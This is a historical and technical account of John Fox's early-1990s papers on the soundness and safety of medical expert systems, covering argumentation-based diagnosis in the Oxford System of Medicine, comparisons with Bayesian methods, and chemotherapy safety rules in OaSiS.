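# John Fox's early-1990s arguments on the soundness and safety of expert systems

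## Medical expert systems and the safety worries of 1990

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialist field by reasoning from stored knowledge. Researchers built the first well-known ones in the 1970s, several of them for medicine. By the 1980s people were using the same techniques to find faults in equipment and to advise on social security benefits. Most of the medical programs are decision support systems, which help a doctor decide but leave the doctor responsible for the decision. Around 1990 a public argument began about whether anyone should trust such programs where bad advice could injure or kill. John Fox, a cognitive scientist who built medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, addressed that question in a series of papers between 1990 and 1994.

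The stored knowledge often takes the form of if-then rules. Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, a tutorial for newcomers, gives an example that amounts to this:

> If the patient has anaemia, then the patient needs an iron supplement.

Rules like this one and plain facts ("leukaemia is a kind of cancer") make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them. It can work forwards from the patient's data, applying every rule whose "if" part the data satisfy and adding the conclusions to the data, until it reaches a diagnosis or a recommendation. It can also work backwards from a conclusion it has to establish, finding rules that would yield it and prompting the user for any missing data. The engine itself contains no medical knowledge, and in Fox's account nearly all the power of an expert system comes from how good and complete the knowledge base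 is.

The engine can still cause harm. Fox pairs the anaemia rule with a more specific one that calls for investigation if the patient has both anaemia and an enlarged spleen. A patient with both signs satisfies both rules, but iron might be the wrong response because the two signs together may point to a serious disease. So the engine has to give the specific rule precedence, and someone has to have written that rule.

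Fox came to this work from experimental psychology. According to Wyatt's *Recollections of John Fox* (2022), Fox took a doctorate at Cambridge, worked at Carnegie Mellon with the AI founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, set up the Advanced Computation Laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in 1981, and founded the journal *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1984. When Luke Muehlhauser asked about the interest in safety much later, in *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox said that a medical program might contain programming errors, recommend bad practice, or erode the skills of the doctors who use it.

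### Probabilities or rules

Programs for medical decisions are older than expert systems. Experiments with numerical methods began in the 1960s, and their theory was statistical decision theory. Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, take their statement of it from the statistician Dennis Lindley. Give each uncertain state of affairs a probability. Give each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it would be. Then choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities:

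EU(action) = sum over states of P(state, given the data) × U(action, state)

Suppose a surgeon puts the probability of appendicitis at 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 100, operating scores 90 if the appendix is inflamed and 85 if it is healthy, while waiting scores 40 if it is inflamed and 100 if it is healthy. Operating then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 85 = 86.5, and waiting has 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82, so the surgeon should operate. If the probability were below about 0.23, waiting would be the better choice. A diagnostic program typically calculates the probability using Bayes' rule and a table of how often each symptom occurs with each disease.

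Fox and Krause grant that programs in this tradition often perform well when someone can supply the numbers, and that their performance declines smoothly as the data get worse. But the numbers are hard to get. Medical textbooks call a symptom "typical" or "common" without giving a frequency. Collecting proper frequencies can take years, mostly because some diseases are rare, and figures from one clinic may not hold in another. Doctors can guess the probabilities instead, but psychologists have documented how biased such guesses are. Utilities are even harder to assign. A drug may be painless, cheap and easy to take at home, while surgery may succeed more often but leave the patient worse off for years, and there is no obvious single scale for weighing all these factors.

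Two further complaints would apply even if the numbers were perfect. Doctors find it hard to relate probabilities and utilities to the reasons they would normally give for a decision, so they can't easily check or overrule the program. The method also starts only after a human analyst has settled what decision needs to be made, which options exist and what information bears on them, which is much of the work in a clinic.

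Fox and Krause add in a footnote that many people reject these criticisms and agree with Lindley that expected utility is the only correct way to decide. Lindley's supporters can reasonably reply to the complaint about missing numbers that a doctor who writes "if A, then do B" has implicitly weighed the same probabilities and utilities. The complaint about who frames the decision is harder to answer because Lindley's method doesn't cover it.

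In 1980 Fox and two colleagues compared two programs on patients with reliable diagnoses of one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program used a table of symptom and disease probabilities. The other used crude rules without numbers, such as one that considered cancer possible in any elderly patient who had lost weight. Both got about 70% right. Fox and Krause cite similar findings for gynaecology and for heart attacks, where a simple unweighted rule did as well as a precise calculation. The appendicitis example suggests why, since every probability from 0.24 to 1 leads to the same advice. These results support Fox's view that the field had overrated precision, but they are weak evidence of safety. In the gynaecological study the two methods differed on the rare diagnoses, and a doctor might want help precisely when a patient has a rare disease that nobody suspects.

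The rule-based tradition developed partly in response to these troubles. Its best-known program was MYCIN, described by Edward Shortliffe in 1976, which reasoned about bacterial infections. MYCIN attached a number called a certainty factor to the conclusions of its rules. Under one rule, if an organism comes from a blood culture and grew both with and without oxygen, there is evidence that it is facultative (able to live either way), with certainty 0.8, or anaerobic, with certainty 0.2. The program combined these factors using its own method as further rules fired.

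Fox and Krause found that rules often made a program neither easy to understand nor flexible, though they were supposed to do both. Showing a doctor the rule behind a recommendation doesn't explain why anyone should believe the rule. Critics also called the programs brittle, because performance can collapse suddenly, with no sign to the user, when a case arises that the knowledge base doesn't cover. A statistical program given poor data tends to get worse gradually. In the anaemia example, if nobody had thought to write the second rule, the program would recommend iron for the patient with the enlarged spleen with the same apparent confidence as for everyone else.

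Mathematicians also objected to the home-made methods that expert systems used to calculate uncertainty. Developers had no systematic way to represent costs, benefits and preferences, and they often built knowledge bases with ad hoc tools. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) later surveyed the emerging methods for checking these systems, and named financial loss and human suffering as consequences of a poor one. Fox and Krause thought the most serious and most neglected criticism was that expert systems rested on no general theory of decision making, or even a clear statement of what a decision is. Without such a theory, nobody can say whether a program is sound or predict how it will behave when conditions are bad.

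Fox and Krause argue that convincing trials are notoriously hard to get in a field as complex as medicine, so a designer needs reasons in advance to expect that a procedure will work. Brittleness strengthens their case, because a brittle program can do well on the patients in a trial and still fail on patients the trial didn't include.

### The Boden report

In 1989 the Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of technology, published a short book on all this. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, chaired the working party, so people called it the Boden report. Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues (1989), in *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, looked at finance, law, education, the military and health. ("Knowledge-based system" was a broader name for the same kind of program.)

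In *Expert systems present a moral maze*, the computer journalist David Tebbutt (1989) paraphrased the five ways in which the working party thought such a program could fail. The stored information may be wrong, the rules may be unreliable, a word may have one meaning in the program and another for its user, an unexpected input may disrupt the program, or the people affected may not share the values built into it. The list is useful for assessing Fox's programme. A better logic might help with unreliable rules and unexpected inputs, but it would do little about wrong facts and nothing about values that a patient rejects.

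The working party warned most strongly about programs that act without a human in the loop, especially military ones. It argued that because nobody can test a battle management system in a realistic setting, nobody can know whether it works "until it is too late". Tebbutt, in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, found this line alarming. The book ended with thirteen recommendations. It proposed legislation to ensure the public knew what kind of program they were dealing with, and included a code of practice for people in the field.

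Fox cited the Boden report twice, in slightly different terms. In 1990 he mentioned calls to restrict "unsupervised or autonomous systems" in safety-critical situations. His 1992 paper with Krause describes a much broader call, to restrict decision support systems in such situations. Reviews from the time favour the narrower reading. Richard Thomas (1990), in *Book reviews*, quotes the report's working party as "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications, and regrets that it could not specifically exclude safety-critical uses. There was real alarm, which the BBC programme *Electric Avenue* covered in 1989, but the working party did not call for advisory programs to be kept out of hospitals.

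Another reviewer in the same issue, J. E. Nicholls of the Programming Research Group at Oxford, pointed out that a knowledge base can contain an expert's errors of judgement as well as ordinary bugs, and that errors of judgement are harder to spot. This problem bears directly on Fox's later proposals. Some programs display their chain of reasoning so that the user can check it, but Nicholls thought few users could evaluate such a display, and that it would mostly make the program look more reliable than it was. Nicholls also expected people in AI to ignore warnings about good practice in the rush to install new systems.

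### What Fox asked of a decision system

In an editorial titled *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) argued that AI researchers had concentrated on inference, or drawing conclusions, and had neglected how to act on those conclusions. A program can reason correctly about what is wrong with a patient and still have no good way to choose a treatment, or to judge whether it has enough information to choose one.

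The subtitle asks whether builders should be "simulating experts or building formal theories", and Fox wanted some of each. Decades of psychology had shown that experts judge probabilities poorly, so copying their stated knowledge into a program is risky. But the psychologist James Shanteau had studied what experts do well. They know what is relevant, when to make an exception to a general rule, and which decisions to leave alone, and classical decision theory covers little of this.

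Fox then drew up two groups of requirements, one for performance and one for responsibility. To perform well, a system must make good decisions even on degraded data, which includes judging how reliable its sources are and looking for others. It must also work out what kind of decision the situation calls for and be able to change its goals as the situation changes. For responsibility, people must be able to find out why a decision led to an error, and where practical a skilled supervisor must be able to override the system. For that, Fox thought, a program must be able to examine its own decision process: the options, data, assumptions and conclusions, the goal of the decision, and the justification for its method.

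The Boden working party worried most about autonomous programs, but Fox's remedy would give the program more discretion, letting it decide when a decision is due and how to make it. Fox argued that a rigid procedure copes badly with the unforeseen and so needs constant watching. That is reasonable, but a flexible program can also do more things that nobody foresaw, and the editorial gives no way to limit them.

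In a longer paper for the Royal Society the same year, *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions*, Fox (1990) required programs that assist with hazardous decisions to be theoretically sound, flexible in unpredictable environments, and accountable to supervisors and auditors. Fox proposed a "symbolic decision procedure", written in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), and described the classical numerical method as a special case of it. The mathematics did not yet support the claim that the procedure was sound. More than twenty years later, in *The CREDO stack*, Fox called the early version "an informal theory whose properties and limitations were unclear".

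By 1992 the list had grown to four. Fox and Krause first ask for robustness, meaning that performance must "decline gracefully" when conditions are poor. They admit that this needs a criterion for a good decision, but they don't supply one. Flexibility means coping with several decisions that affect one another, because a doctor making a diagnosis usually also has to order tests and consider treatments, and sometimes has to ask whether any decision is necessary. Accountability means that people can use explanations or an audit trail to trace an error to its cause, clearly enough to assign credit or blame, and that a skilled supervisor can step in. Nicholls's objection applies here, since an account of the reasoning helps only people who can spot its faults.

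The last requirement is soundness, by which Fox and Krause mean that the critical parts of the design should rest on "a well developed and justified theory". They call this axiomatic. Their sense of soundness is broader than the one in logic, where a system is sound if it derives only valid conclusions. Their own candidate for the theory was argumentation, in which the program collects and weighs the reasons for and against each option.

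Safety itself is on neither list. Fox and Krause open with the fear of catastrophic errors, but a program could meet all four of their requirements and still recommend a dangerous dose, if the medical knowledge behind the recommendation was incomplete. Fox took up that gap in 1993. The main papers run as follows:

- 1990: the editorial *Safe expert systems*, in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*.
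- 1990: *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions*, in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*.
- 1990: *Logic engineering for knowledge engineering*, with four colleagues, on the Oxford System of Medicine, a program for general practitioners.
- 1991: *Symbolic decision theory and autonomous systems*, with Paul Krause.
- March 1992: *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, also with Krause.
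- April 1993: *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, volume 5, number 2, pages 159 to 179.
- 1993: *Decision-Support Systems as Safety-Critical Components*, an editorial calling for a "safety culture" in medical computing.
- 1994: Fox, Hammond and colleagues, *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, on the RED project, which looked for general rules of safety reasoning.
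- October 1994: *Safety and decision support in oncology*, a related paper on the safety analysis of a prototype for cancer doctors.

Only the abstract of the April 1993 paper is openly available, so the details of its argument have to come from the companion papers. In those papers, Fox argued that an expert system needs a sound logical basis, but that soundness does not guarantee safe advice, so the designer must also give the system an explicit way to reason about safety.

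## Sound reasoning in the Oxford System of Medicine

First-order logic is sound in the logician's narrow sense. It is also complete, meaning that it can derive everything that follows from its premises. Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, explains that a doctor can therefore rely on the program's conclusions to follow from the knowledge in it, and on the program not to miss a relevant one. Lucas adds that this doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is medically right. If someone has entered that penicillin is safe for everybody, a sound program will validly deduce that it is safe for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

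Fox's broader sense of soundness also covers how builders collect the knowledge and how the program uses its conclusions to make a choice. Fox and Krause argue that a program's soundness is in doubt if its builders put the knowledge base together ad hoc, even if its logic is well understood.

### Logic programming and the life-cycle

In the April 1993 paper Fox preferred logic programming, combined with a software development life-cycle, to ad hoc rule writing. In logic programming the programmer writes down statements and the computer works out what follows from them. Two lines of Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, might be:

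```
causes(gastric_ulcer, stomach_pain).
candidate(Disease) :- symptom(S), causes(Disease, S).
```

The first line states that a gastric ulcer causes stomach pain. The second states that a disease is a candidate diagnosis if the patient has a symptom that the disease causes. Given that the patient has stomach pain, Prolog derives that gastric ulcer is a candidate. The second line isn't specific to any disease, so it works for every disease whose effects someone has entered. With ordinary if-then rules, an author might instead write a separate rule for each pairing of symptom and disease. Fox and Krause thought that general statements would make programs less brittle, because a program could reason about cases for which nobody had written a specific rule.

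Logic also gives each statement a fixed meaning. In many rule-based systems, by contrast, the result depends on how the inference engine chooses between rules that apply at the same time, as with the two anaemia rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a developer who misunderstands that procedure can check the knowledge base thoroughly and still get a program that behaves unexpectedly. Prolog only approximates this ideal, because it tries statements in the order they appear and its "not" means only that it failed to prove something.

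Conventional software teams follow a development life-cycle of specification, design, coding, testing and maintenance. Expert system builders tended to start with a prototype and extend it, an approach O'Keefe and O'Leary call "middle-out" design. This makes it hard to know when to validate the result. A specification gives the team something to check the program against. Lucas cites the 1993 paper for its work with (ML)², a logic-based language for writing such specifications.

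### How the program argues

*The design of the Oxford System of Medicine* (Gordon, O'Neil and colleagues, 1990) describes a PC-based prototype that gave primary care doctors interactive help during consultations. General practice is a hard test for any decision aid because patients can arrive with almost any medical problem.

The program reasons by collecting arguments. Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, write an argument as a triple that the program derives from its knowledge base, KB:

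KB ⊢ (P, S, G)

P is a proposition, such as "this patient has a gastric ulcer". S is a sign that records whether the argument leaves P confirmed, eliminated, supported or opposed. G is the grounds, the facts and general theories that the program used in the argument.

Two arguments about P are distinct if they differ in sign or in grounds. A second argument for P is a further reason to believe it, whereas in ordinary logic one proof establishes P and a second adds nothing.

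The triples also help with contradictions. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a knowledge base that implied both that a patient had an ulcer and that the patient didn't would also imply that the patient needed every drug. Medical knowledge is full of conflicts, but the Oxford program can hold an argument for the ulcer and an argument against it as separate records without contradiction. Fox and Krause also divide the knowledge base into separate theories (causal, anatomical, statistical and so on) because they can't guarantee that the theories agree with one another.

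Four rules then combine the arguments about a proposition:

- P is **conceivable** if no argument eliminates it.
- P is **possible** if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- P is **plausible** if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- P is **confirmed** if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

In symbols, the third rule is (P, plausible) ← (P, possible) ∧ ¬∃G (P, opposed, G).

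The rules contain no numbers and don't count arguments. A disease is "possible" whether it has six arguments for it and one against, or one for and six against. Fox and Krause admit that the categories are coarse but report that they were adequate for the Oxford system and for BOSS, a version for cancer medicine. They say a designer could define a more complex set of rules to make finer distinctions. Another method they describe is to add up the arguments and choose the option with the highest ratio of pros to cons. This needs no numerical data about the diseases.

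An eliminating argument also overrides all others. If one argument confirms a disease and another eliminates it, the disease isn't even conceivable, so a single mistaken eliminating argument can rule out the right diagnosis, whatever the evidence for it.

### The case of Fred Smith

Fox and Krause's 1992 paper describes an imaginary patient, Fred Smith, who is young, has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. The four rules come from their 1991 paper, so applying them to Fred is an illustration, not a record of what the Oxford program did.

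The pain and weight loss could come from gastric cancer or a gastric ulcer. Because there are two explanations, the program has a decision to make, so it looks for relevant information: Fred's age, his appetite, and an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach). Fred's youth is an argument against both diseases and for a duodenal ulcer, which is more common in young patients. His normal appetite is an argument against cancer. Some days later, the endoscopy comes back completely negative.

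| Diagnosis | Arguments for | Arguments against | Before endoscopy | After endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric cancer | Pain, weight loss | Youth, normal appetite | Possible | Not conceivable |
| Gastric ulcer | Pain, weight loss | Youth | Possible | Not conceivable |
| Duodenal ulcer | Youth | None | Plausible | Not conceivable |
| No organic disease | None | None | Conceivable | Confirmed |

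Fox and Krause treat the endoscopy as conclusive, so in the last column it eliminates all three diseases. "No organic disease" still needs its own confirming argument, without which it would remain only conceivable. For that, someone must have entered a general statement that symptoms like Fred's, with a clear endoscopy, have no organic cause. Given that statement, the recommendation is antacids.

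In this example, a doctor who wonders why cancer has dropped off the list can look at the grounds and find the endoscopy there, whereas a probability of 0.02 would be much harder to question in this way.

The example also shows how much the system's conclusions depend on what people have entered. Before the test, duodenal ulcer ranks highest partly because the knowledge base in the example holds no argument against it. Textbooks traditionally associate pain soon after eating with gastric ulcers more than duodenal ones. Adding that as an opposing argument lowers duodenal ulcer to "possible", level with cancer. Under the rules, a diagnosis ranks higher when there is no argument against it, even if that is only because nobody thought of one. A tumour of the pancreas can also cause pain and weight loss, and a camera in the stomach will often not reveal it. If the knowledge base doesn't mention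 the pancreas, the system reasons as before and Fred is sent home with antacids, even if he has such a tumour.

The four rules don't determine when to stop and decide. Before the endoscopy they rank duodenal ulcer first, but they don't settle whether to wait for the test or treat the ulcer straight away. Fox and Krause suggest that a doctor might act only if no further information could change the ranking, or might insist on a diagnosis that explains all the symptoms. Sometimes the doctor doesn't need to choose between diagnoses. Once cancer is ruled out, for example, there is no need to tell gastric and duodenal ulcers apart, because the same drugs treat both. But Fox and Krause concede that finding general criteria for being "persuaded" is "a poorly understood business". This is a serious gap, given that their main complaint about expert systems was the lack of a theory of decision making.

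Each individual argument comes from ordinary deduction, which is sound in the logician's sense. The four rules are definitions that Fox and Krause found "intuitively appealing and logically coherent" but did not derive from anything more basic. In 1991 they said they were in the early stages of formalising argumentation. The theory meant to justify the prototype came later. According to Fox, the group worked out a formal system called LA, for "logic of argument", in papers from 1992 to 1995.

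### What 70% accuracy shows about safety

The main evidence that a program could do without precise probabilities was the 1980 comparison, using the records of about 400 patients, in which a rule-based program and a Bayesian program both scored about 70%. The rule-based program chose the diagnosis with the best ratio of pros to cons. It requested only half the available symptom data, which would be an advantage in a short consultation. Fox and Krause note that 70% is respectable in this field, where diagnosis from the patient's history alone often does much worse.

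They describe the gynaecological study as a test of a "purely symbolic" system, which differed from a probabilistic one only on diagnoses with a prior probability (how likely a diagnosis is before anyone looks at the patient's symptoms) of 0.03 or less. However, in *Qualitative Probability versus Quantitative Probability in Clinical Diagnosis*, Chard (1991) describes simulating the symptoms of a case of pelvic infection and applying Bayes' theorem twice, once with exact probabilities and once with rough categories such as "likely" and "unlikely". For conditions with a prior probability of at least 0.2, two or three categories did virtually as well as exact figures. This is good evidence that Bayes' theorem tolerates rough inputs, but much weaker evidence for argumentation, which doesn't use Bayes' theorem.

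Chard concluded that a symbolic method would be at no disadvantage as long as it could detect the less common conditions. That requirement matters more for safety than the overall result. Among 400 patients, a disease with a prior probability of 0.03 would occur about 12 times. A program that missed all 12 cases would lose three percentage points of accuracy, but the sampling error on a score of 70% from 400 patients is about four and a half points either way, so the loss could easily go undetected. Since every patient in the 1980 study had one of the same five conditions, the study also couldn't show what either program would do with a sixth.

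O'Keefe and O'Leary make the same point with bankruptcies. In any year 95 to 98% of American firms stay solvent, so a program that never predicts a bankruptcy will be right at least 95% of the time but useless. They suggest choosing test cases that cover the range of problems a system will meet, and asking which errors are tolerable. In an average, mistaking an ulcer for indigestion counts the same as mistaking cancer for indigestion. Weighting those errors requires something close to the utilities that Fox and Krause found so hard to assign.

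### The Bayesian objection

Those who sided with Lindley thought the whole enterprise was a mistake. Fox and Krause cite *In defence of probability* (1985), by the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, as a leading criticism of how expert systems handled uncertainty.

A standard Bayesian argument uses bets. Suppose you believe to degree 0.6 that Fred has an ulcer, and also to degree 0.6 that he doesn't. Then you should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if he has one, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if he hasn't. You have spent £1.20 and will get back £1 whatever is wrong with Fred. If your degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, they can't commit you to bets that guarantee a loss like this.

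The Oxford program assigned no such degrees of belief, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. But a doctor who acts on its output is still betting with Fred's health. "Possible" might mean one chance in ten of cancer or one in ten thousand, and a doctor deciding whether to order an unpleasant test needs to know which.

Fox replied by citing evidence that precise numbers often make little difference to the diagnosis. With Krause, Fox argued that numbers give "illusory precision" where good statistics don't exist, and that a designer can replace the signs with statistics where they do. The signs can also be read probabilistically, with "supported" meaning only that the evidence raises the probability of P by an unstated amount. Fox's most important reply was that Bayesian theory does not cover how to frame the decision, which is left to somebody else.

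Other researchers were sympathetic to some of this. In the late 1980s, Clark, Baldwin and colleagues debated the subject in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, a set of short commentaries in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. Fox complained there that preoccupation with quantitative detail "has distracted us" from the limits of the traditional theories. David Spiegelhalter, a leading Bayesian, agreed that probability doesn't suit everything that people call uncertainty. Another contributor, John Lemmer, calculated that a full probability distribution over ten yes-or-no events takes 1,024 numbers, which no expert would supply.

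Lemmer also cited MYCIN's certainty factors as a warning. They won acceptance because they looked like Bayesian methods, but analysis later exposed unwarranted assumptions hidden in them, and the group that invented them gave them up. The warning applies to Fox because counting pros and cons also hides an assumption, in that two symptoms count as separate reasons even when they nearly always occur together.

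The claim that probability was impractical did not hold up well. Spiegelhalter and others were already drawing networks that show which variables directly affect which, and these need far fewer numbers than the full probability distribution. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) described Pathfinder, a probabilistic program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. Some years later, Oniśko, Lucas and Druzdzel judged in *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems* that probabilistic expert systems had come to match rule-based ones in theory and in practical use. Fox's point about framing the decision held up better. Fox and Krause objected that someone has to draw the network before the patient arrives, although they thanked a referee for pointing out that others were working on the problem.

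### Testing or theory

Most developers in this period tried a program on cases to establish that it worked. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish verification ("building the system right") from validation ("building the right system"), and a survey of developers found that test cases were the main method of validation. In one of the more careful evaluations, nine people and MYCIN each worked through ten cases, and eight evaluators rated the hundred answers.

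O'Keefe and O'Leary call this kind of check criterion validity, because it compares the output with an outside standard. A system has construct validity if it agrees with the theory behind it. They observe that most builders collected knowledge with no underlying theory, so there was nothing to check the system against. Fox was in effect asking for construct validity, which can expose faults that no test case triggers.

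Lucas gives two examples of logic doing this. Researchers translated HEPAR, a rule-based program for liver disease, into first-order logic and ran it through an automatic theorem prover, which found several inconsistencies in the original rules. A short checker written in Prolog also found some very subtle medical inconsistencies in CADIAG-1/BIN, a program for general internal medicine. These successes are modest but concrete, and they come from outside Fox's laboratory. Checking can become slow as rules are added. KB-Reducer, a tool that O'Keefe and O'Leary describe, took 40 seconds to check 30 rules and ten hours to check 370. Such tools also cannot detect a false fact that is consistent with everything else, or the omission of a disease.

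Translation into logic can also introduce errors. Lucas gives the example of writing "infection causes fever" as "if infection, then fever". Logic then permits the inference that a patient without a fever has no infection, but a patient can have an infection without a fever. The Oxford system avoided this by storing causation as a relation between two things, as in the Prolog lines above, instead of as an "if-then" statement. A proof that the logic is sound won't prevent this error, so an author has to know to store causation this way.

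Lucas broadly favoured using logic in medicine, mainly because it forces developers to work out what their medical concepts mean. But in 1995 medical logic was still mostly a research topic with few practical systems, and Lucas thought testing remained indispensable. Programs in the Oxford tradition propose candidate diagnoses, refine them and then accept or reject them, but medical science had no agreed theory of diagnosis against which to check that procedure.

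## Safety rules for chemotherapy in the OaSiS system

Even a knowledge base with no false entries can lead to dangerous advice, because medical knowledge is incomplete. Hammond, Harris and colleagues, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, mention two cancer drugs, taxol and cisplatin. Doctors always give taxol first, because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. The trial the paper cites for this appeared in 1991. An expert system built in 1990 could have contained everything then known about both drugs, without error, and still have recommended cisplatin first.

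In their 1994 paper on the RED project, Fox and colleagues separate two kinds of safety. Intrinsic safety is freedom from faults in the knowledge base and in the program that applies it. Consequential safety is the safety of acting on the program's advice. They argue that an expert system uses knowledge of a field to recommend or take actions, but that this knowledge is always incomplete and often uncertain, and people may not know where it stops applying. Developers can check that the knowledge base has no demonstrable errors and that the program runs as intended, but a system can pass both checks and still give unsafe advice because of something medicine has yet to discover.

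The same argument applies to doctors, who in 1990 might also have given cisplatin first, so it doesn't show that expert systems are more dangerous than the people they advise. Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, saw incomplete knowledge as a problem for the whole field. Robertson thought many methods for building knowledge-based systems were at least as rigorous as those of ordinary software engineering, but that people often applied them to subjects nobody fully understood.

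### Remedies from safety engineering

Fox looked for remedies in industries that already had to manage hazards. Safety engineers follow a safety life-cycle alongside ordinary software development. They list the hazards, judge how likely and serious each is, change the design to remove or control them, and test whether the controls work. In one standard technique, the hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design piece by piece and asks what would happen if there were too much or too little of something, or if it came at the wrong time. These questions are sensible for chemotherapy too. *Safety and decision support in oncology* cites the British Health and Safety Executive's 1987 guidance on programmable electronics and a 1991 draft of an international standard.

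Fox also wanted a formal theory of safety, with definitions in logic that a program could use while advising on a particular patient. Engineers normally put the results of a hazard analysis into the design and a report, but a program can't use that report when a doctor proposes something the designers never considered.

One working model came from the railways. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) described a prototype safety module for ELEKTRA, an Austrian electronic interlocking, the equipment that prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes for trains. The module held about 100 to 200 safety conditions, written as if-then rules. It became known as the "safety bag", a separate expert system that checks each command before the equipment carries it out.

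Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, describe the result as two channels with different designs, which makes a single design mistake less likely to defeat both. The first installation started work in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports a much later one, controlling 188 sets of points in a marshalling yard at Wels. Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* lists ELEKTRA at SIL 4, the highest safety level. This service record is better than that of most expert systems of the period, but it covers the interlocking as a whole and doesn't show how many dangerous commands the safety bag caught.

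Railways are also a much easier case than medicine. Engineers know what makes trains collide and have had more than a century to write the conditions down. If the safety bag rejects a command, the signals can safely stay red while the trains wait. But refusing a cancer treatment is itself a hazard, because the patient can't wait indefinitely.

### The RED project

Fox's group tried out these ideas in RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), according to Tech Monitor a three-year project costing £1.3 million. The Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council funded it under a national programme on safety-critical systems.

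The Imperial Cancer Research Fund was to build an application for managing cancer patients, and Lloyd's Register was to build one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London studied how to represent general safety concepts, such as "fail-safe", in a program. A law firm, Masons, looked at who might be liable when advice went wrong. The software company Integral Solutions hoped eventually to license the tools. The partners planned to give every application a "safety argumentation manager", which would apply the method of collecting arguments for and against an option to safety.

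Fox and colleagues write that the RED project aimed to find general rules for safety reasoning by studying applications, to formalise a decision procedure that could apply those rules explicitly, and to adapt formal methods from software engineering to specify and verify knowledge bases. Verification deals with intrinsic safety, while the safety rules were meant to address consequential safety. Fox later told Muehlhauser that RED had aimed at a general design for autonomous agents as trustworthy as people doing comparable tasks. The cancer application, OaSiS, was more modest and left the final plan to be negotiated between doctor and program.

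### Four general rules

For many cancers nobody knows the best treatment, so oncologists enter patients in clinical trials that compare several. Each trial has a protocol, a document that sets out the treatment in detail. A clinic may be using up to 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. OaSiS helps doctors apply them. Hammond (1994), in *OaSiS*, describes it as a Prolog program with a highly graphical interface, intended to make treatment safer and more consistent and to improve record keeping.

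Before building OaSiS, Hammond's team read many protocols and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff about what could go wrong. An effective dose is usually close to a life-threatening one. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow, which leaves patients open to dangerous infections and bleeding. Some drugs cause damage as the total dose builds up over time, as bleomycin does to the lungs. Patients had also died after receiving the wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug into the spinal fluid. The team left out radiotherapy machines and other equipment that delivers treatment, although software faults in such equipment can also kill patients.

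From this review they wrote general safety rules that name no drug. They set out four in detail:

| Rule | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive action | A necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, and some other action helps to avoid it and fits the plan | Give fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting |
| Warning | A necessary treatment becomes hazardous if someone carries it out wrongly | Infuse piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures |
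| Avoiding aggravated effects | A second action would make a treatment's hazardous effect worse or more likely, and an alternative would not | Avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and just after it |
| Avoiding reduced efficacy | An action makes a necessary treatment work less well, and is either unnecessary or replaceable | Avoid aspirin with interferon, since indomethacin doesn't weaken it |

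The rules work only with specific facts about the drugs. Staff must shake one hormone suspension well before giving it, but must never shake GM-CSF, a drug that stimulates the bone marrow. A program could not work out this difference from general principles. With a good pharmacological knowledge base, it could also use the preventive rule to write safety instructions for a new trial protocol. One drawback, according to Hammond and colleagues, was that highly trained clinicians might find the results patronising.

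### Gentamicin during cisplatin treatment

Suppose a patient on cisplatin develops a serious infection, and the doctor adds the antibiotic gentamicin to the plan. Both drugs can damage the kidneys. OaSiS treats the change as an update to a database of treatment decisions and checks it against its integrity constraints, the conditions that every update has to satisfy. Lucas prints the relevant one. With the names changed, it amounts to this:

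```
:- suggested(New, Plan),
   part_of(Existing, Plan),
   causes(Existing, Effect),
   hazardous(Effect),
   worsens(New, Effect),
   avoidable(New, Plan).
```

Unlike an ordinary Prolog rule, this one has no conclusion to the left of the `:-` sign, so it states that its six conditions must never all be true together. Hammond had used the same technique in RaPiD, a program for designing partial dentures, where one constraint requires every artificial tooth to be on the arch of the jaw.

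For this patient, the knowledge base and the current plan might supply five facts:

```
part_of(cisplatin, plan).
causes(cisplatin, kidney_damage).
hazardous(kidney_damage).
worsens(gentamicin, kidney_damage).
avoidable(gentamicin, plan).
```

The doctor's entry adds a sixth, `suggested(gentamicin, plan)`. All the conditions now hold, with gentamicin as the new action, cisplatin as the existing one and kidney damage as the effect. In Lucas's notation, the knowledge base KB and the constraints I are consistent, but adding the user's update U makes KB ∪ I ∪ U inconsistent. Logic alone doesn't determine which part is wrong. The program treats its own knowledge as correct and the update as the error, so the doctor has to look for a safer antibiotic.

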